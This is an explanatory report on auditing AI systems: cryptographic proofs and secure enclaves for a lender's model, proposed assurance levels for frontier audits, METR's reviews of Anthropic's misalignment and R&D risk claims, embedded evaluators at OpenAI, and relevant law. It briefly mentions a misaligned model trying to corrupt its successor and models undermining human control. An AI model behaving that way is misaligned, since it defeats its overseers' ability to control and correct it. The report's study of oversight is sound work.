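| zkLLMPoT (2026) | Language models, 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | The loss on one text of 512 word pieces | 41 to 59 seconds | 0.4 seconds | 18 to 21 MB |

In every case, checking a proof is much faster than producing it, so the developer does most of the computation. The figures for language models are the least certain. Liang and colleagues timed the main operations separately, on synthetic numbers, and added up the results to estimate a proving time of 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. An earlier system, zkLLM, took 15 minutes to prove one answer from a model of that size.

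If a lender uses a language model and each proof takes 50 seconds, an audit of claim 2 would take one graphics processor about six weeks. That audit would cover 36,889 men and as many women, enough for a margin of one percentage point. A large lender could run it once a year, but the largest language models have hundreds of times as many parameters as the ones in the table. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) calls such proofs computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters.

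### Attestation by a secure chip

A less demanding way to certify a calculation is to run it on hardware that the lender cannot tamper with. Some processors contain a *trusted execution environment*, or secure enclave, an isolated area designed to prevent even the computer's owner from reading or altering its contents. An audit of claim 2 inside an enclave would have five steps.

1. The lender and the auditor agree on a program that runs a model on test applications and calculates the gap.
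2. The lender loads the program and its secret weights into the enclave.
3. The chip hashes what the lender loaded. Engineers call this hash a *measurement*.
4. The enclave runs the program, and the chip signs the measurement and the result with a key that never leaves it.
5. The auditor checks that the signature belongs to a genuine chip, and that the measurement matches the agreed program and the lender's published commitment.

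The signed statement is an *attestation*. It establishes much the same thing as the proof in the earlier procedure, that a particular program and model produced a particular result. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) treats enclaves and cryptographic proofs as two ways to build a "trusted computer", one that can show it ran the intended program. Enclaves are already in commercial use, and nearly half of the blocks on Ethereum, a large blockchain, come from systems that use them.

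An enclave runs the model directly instead of translating it into equations, so it usually works at close to normal speed and can handle far larger models. But the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer, because only the manufacturer can confirm that a signing key belongs to a genuine chip, and the auditor relies on the chip's design to keep the lender out of the enclave. With a zero-knowledge proof, the auditor relies on mathematical assumptions that cryptographers anywhere can study, and it doesn't matter whose computer produced the proof.

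Scaramuzza and colleagues recommend full zero-knowledge proofs for audits on demand, when someone asks about a particular model or decision. For services that answer a constant stream of requests, they describe options that need less computing, including enclaves and a method that proves only a random sample of answers. A complaint about a refused loan calls for an audit on demand, because it concerns one decision and a few minutes of computing would hardly delay the lender's reply.

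### What a valid proof leaves open

All of these certificates depend on assumptions and can fail if one of them is wrong. The assumptions may be about a mathematical problem, the software that checks the proof or the maker of a chip.

As with formal verification, a proof covers only the property that someone specified. A lender that charges women more interest could still validly prove that it approves men and women at nearly the same rate. Secrecy makes this problem worse because the auditor cannot read the weights, where they might notice a fault that nobody asked about.

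The proof also applies only to the version of the model that the lender committed to. Most of these systems work on a copy of the model with its weights rounded to whole-number steps, and the lender can avoid a mismatch by using that copy for its real decisions. The proofs usually reveal the model's architecture, meaning the number and size of its layers. Zhong and colleagues suggest adding dummy layers to hide the exact dimensions.

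A proof also cannot show that the information in an application is true. If a credit agency wrongly reports that an applicant went bankrupt, the lender can still prove that its committed model refused her on the basis of that report. Allen and colleagues note that a trusted computer can confirm which source a piece of data came from, but not whether the source is right.

The applicant could also know for certain that the audited model refused her, and that its approval gap is within three points, without learning why. A proof could still help her if the lender gives a reason, such as that three years of credit history would have led to approval. The lender could run the altered application through the committed model and prove that the outcome is "approved". She could then rely on the explanation without trusting the lender, although the lender would still choose which explanation to give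 her. Kroll and colleagues suggest a similar proof that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's sex were reversed.

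## Who checks the claims of AI developers

A cryptographic proof can show that the lender's decision to refuse an applicant came from one sealed model. A claim that the lender's use of AI poses little risk to customers is broader. It covers every model the lender runs, the staff who can overrule those models, and how the company handles complaints. An auditor could verify all four of the lender's original claims and still not know whether this one is true.

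*Frontier* developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, make similar claims about much greater harms. In August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from *misalignment* as low. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developer did not intend. External tests, proofs and inspection of a model's internals can supply evidence about claims like Anthropic's, but someone has to put the evidence together, and the company holds much of it.

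### Why publication is not enough

Miles Brundage, who led the 2020 report on verifiable claims, has since founded AVERI, a nonprofit institute that promotes audits of frontier developers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want independent experts to check developers' safety and security claims using the companies' confidential information. They think more openness would not be enough. Companies have good reason to withhold details that would help attackers or competitors, and some other details mean little to non-experts. Companies also rarely publish the exact conditions of a test or reveal whether they softened or left out bad results.

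Auditors can also assess a model correctly but draw the wrong conclusion about the company. For example, an auditor might clear the lender's model for personal loans while a worse one decides credit card applications. The lender might also loosen a filter in front of a model that has already been audited. Two systems that are safe separately may be unsafe together, and a lender with a well-protected website may keep its model's weights on a poorly protected server. Brundage and colleagues call such mistakes *abstraction errors* and want auditors to avoid them by examining a developer's governance and computing hardware as well as its models. Hardware matters because unexplained computing time may have gone into a model the auditors never heard about.

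Outside evaluators have often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. By then the company may have used it internally for a long time. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of a misaligned model that tries to corrupt its successor while still inside the company. Testing the finished model would be too late to prevent that. Apollo Research is an outside evaluator, and several of Brundage's coauthors work for it or for similar organisations, so they have a professional interest in deeper access, though this does not weaken their examples.

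### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At each higher level, auditors see more and take less on trust.

| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | What they take on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000 to $600,000 |
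| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the internals of key systems, computing records, safety documents, staff in several departments | That the parts they sampled are typical, and that the company is not deceiving them | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data, relevant staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
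| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus unannounced inspections and tests of the hardware for tampering | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat or broken well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors might report that they found no evidence in three weeks of testing that a model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. They would probably notice an obvious gap between the company's policy and its documents, but not a deliberate deception. At AAL-2, auditors repeat some of the company's own tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one in use, which is the lender's claim 4. They can catch carelessness and cherry-picked results, but could still miss a secret training run.

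AAL-3 auditors should catch most concealment. AAL-4 is for readers who assume that the company will cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues compare it to verifying arms control treaties, and have in mind an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

The top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, are not yet feasible. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if large investments began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Passing an audit at AAL-1 or AAL-2 does not show that a company is honest, because the auditors assume that it is. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that their cost figures are loose estimates.

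### METR's review of a claim of low risk

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined Anthropic's claim about misalignment in October 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers models up to July 15 and bases the claim on eight smaller claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Another is that undetected severe misalignment that would affect a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. A third is that Anthropic would probably limit the harm from misalignment it knows about. These claims need quite different evidence, from ability tests to records of how well the company monitors its models. Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low" in February and raised its rating to "low" in August.

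Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of Anthropic's report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". They had less evidence than auditors have at AAL-1, where auditors also test the model themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments and did not change its conclusions.

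METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But the evaluators based this view mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

That last doubt limits what readers can conclude from the agreement. Suppose, with invented figures, that a review of this kind would endorse 95% of true claims of low risk and 60% of false ones. A reader who was 70% confident in the claim beforehand should then be about 79% confident after the endorsement:

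(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.60) = 0.79.

The reasons for agreement matter as much as the verdict, because if a model is safe only because it can't do much harm, the next model may not be, whereas good monitoring might carry over to it. The confidential material changed METR's opinion of the monitoring. Anthropic's internal report included examples that the public version left out, and these led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had sound security reasons for leaving them out, but someone who relied on the published report would have formed too favourable a view, and could not have known it without METR.

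METR had reached a similarly split verdict before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, that the questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

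### Conclusions without the evidence

METR had far more access when it studied how quickly Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of that speed came from AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and analysed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or three times that rate would not have surprised them.

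The public got this conclusion with little of the evidence for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers, which is at least plausible for a document on how to improve models faster. METR was also able to disclose that, midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

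Such disclosures help readers tell which conclusions they can check and which they have to accept on METR's word. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies withheld nothing else important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. Readers can put more weight on its arguments than on those in the November assessment.

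Anthropic was also firmer in public than in private about how much AI was helping its research. It told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement may well have been true, but it left out how close the figure was to two.

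METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR has accepted the main conclusion in all three of these reviews. This could be because the risks really were low or because METR was too lenient, though a lenient reviewer is unlikely to have criticized the arguments so harshly.

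### Terms of access at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, the heads of leading AI developers promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The next month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff had begun to get access similar to employees'. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

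OpenAI followed in November, making agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, each for a defined piece of work. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give more details, and the table compares these with METR's terms at Anthropic.

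| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Limits on publication | Narrow redactions | Redactions of confidential information, though not just because a finding is unfavourable | Redactions of non-public information, and no results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
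| What the evaluators may reveal about those limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether their findings depend on it | How redactions affect their conclusions | Which access they requested, and what OpenAI refused |

Transluce cannot publish results about internal models. This is a serious restriction, since the case for working inside a company rests largely on the risks of models that the public never sees. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than the company's managers will read them. Apollo Research cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

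Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that OpenAI has not kept its promise. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Mowshowitz also thinks that Goodfire's role looks like contract work, because Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. OpenAI could still widen the access, and it has agreed with Transluce to aim for a fuller assessment in early 2027.

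### What the law requires

All of these arrangements are voluntary. American state laws mostly require developers to publish information rather than to let anyone check it. If a law made the lender publish its approval rates, it could report a gap of 2.5 percentage points when the true gap was six, and an outsider would need the lender's records to find out.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, protects employees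 who report dangers, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

A company could comply with California's SB 53 by truthfully stating that no outsider had evaluated its model. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 still helps auditors indirectly, because it requires companies to put claims in writing and makes false claims risky if an employee is willing to come forward.

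New York's RAISE Act imposes similar disclosure duties and sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. The governor signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. It creates an office to oversee developers within the Department of Financial Services, the regulator that investigated the Apple Card. That investigation went beyond disclosure, because the department analysed the bank's records itself instead of relying on the bank's word.

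The European Commission can check frontier models in this stronger sense. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, August 2026) reports that the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale since August 2, 2026. It can fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model when a company's documents do not show whether the company complies, or to investigate serious risks across the EU. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

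The Commission decides when to use this power, so it doesn't amount to a regular audit. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice go somewhat further by promising to have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a suitable evaluator. The code also covers more kinds of risk. Brundage and colleagues note that neither state law deals with social harms such as addiction to AI, which the code partly covers.

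Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments could make an audit a condition of selling AI for sensitive public uses such as health and defence, rather than requiring audits across the whole industry. This would leave out developers with no interest in such contracts. Some frontier companies sell little or nothing, so the researchers do not expect market pressure to be enough either.

### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

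Auditors who want to be hired again have a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues write that this has repeatedly caused problems in industries where companies choose their own auditors, even when the fee does not depend on the result. They want the sector to make progress toward other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026, before it grows much larger. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

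METR took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic, apart from free use of the company's models, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI. But both depend on the companies for access. METR has acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect what companies let it see in future. Individual reviewers can also have conflicts of interest. During the assessment, one member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

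Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has reported that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it. Gyges also argues that METR is too small and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. By contrast, the law puts examiners in banks, so a bank cannot take away their authority.

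The essay appeared in September, before Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reports. METR's published criticism also counts against the suggestion that friendship has silenced it. The point about authority is harder to answer, because METR could tell the public that Anthropic had dropped the check on computing power but could not make the company carry it out.

Many of the proposed remedies come from finance. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, public registers of conflicts of interest, and standard contracts so that companies cannot shop around for easy terms. They think that if a company refuses access without good reason, auditors should count the refusal against it in their conclusions. Their model for overseeing auditors is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting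 scandal. A similar body for AI could inspect audits, have a second team repeat some of them, and withdraw an auditor's licence. It would need legislation, and many of its members would have to come from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

AVERI does not plan to sell audits. But Fortune (2026) reports that AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company and current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers. As an insurer of AI risks, the company would benefit if audits became common. These connections are public and may be harmless, but they show how hard it is to find people who know this industry well and have no stake in it.

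### Box-ticking and the shortage of experts

Once companies know what auditors will measure, they can improve their results without reducing the risk. Fixed checklists make this easier and go out of date quickly, because AI capabilities change within months. But very loose standards let companies look for an auditor who will agree with them. Brundage and colleagues would fix the goals of an audit and let auditors choose the methods. Auditors would keep their test questions secret from developers and could register their criteria for success before seeing the results.

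Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. Apollo will examine four such claims at OpenAI, including that training did not reward models for undermining human control and that models have not attempted to undermine it during internal use. One clear example in OpenAI's records would refute the second claim. By contrast, a checklist item such as "the company monitors internal use" could be true even if the monitoring misses most of what happens. The method still depends on choosing the right claims, since a developer's claims can all be true and still leave out a danger.

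Few people can do this work. METR has a team at Anthropic and plans two assessments at OpenAI. One would cover OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Stricter rules on independence would leave even fewer people, because many experts own shares in the companies or recently worked for them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but let recent employees do narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction. They would also train academics as auditors and create an accreditation system.

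Small audit organisations may avoid the riskiest systems for fear of lawsuits. A developer whose share price fell after a bad report could sue for far more than the auditor earned. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice, drafted so that victims of a faulty system still have someone to sue.

### Findings that expire

METR published its misalignment review about 14 weeks after July 15, the last date Anthropic's report covered. If Anthropic is improving its models at twice the earlier pace, as METR estimates, those weeks produced roughly as much progress on well-specified tasks as 28 weeks used to. METR had agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, so further progress could quickly overturn its conclusion.

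Brundage and colleagues propose checking things more often the faster they change. Auditors would review a company's governance once or twice a year, look again after each major training run, release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for settings that can change overnight. Each finding would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model's version and its safety filters, and would lapse automatically if any of them changed.

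The lender's certificate could easily name the published commitment to the audited model, so that it stops applying as soon as the lender uses different weights. But frontier developers update their systems so often that this rule might leave them without a valid certificate most of the time. Auditors would have to decide which changes are large enough to require a new review, and the field has not yet agreed on how to measure that.
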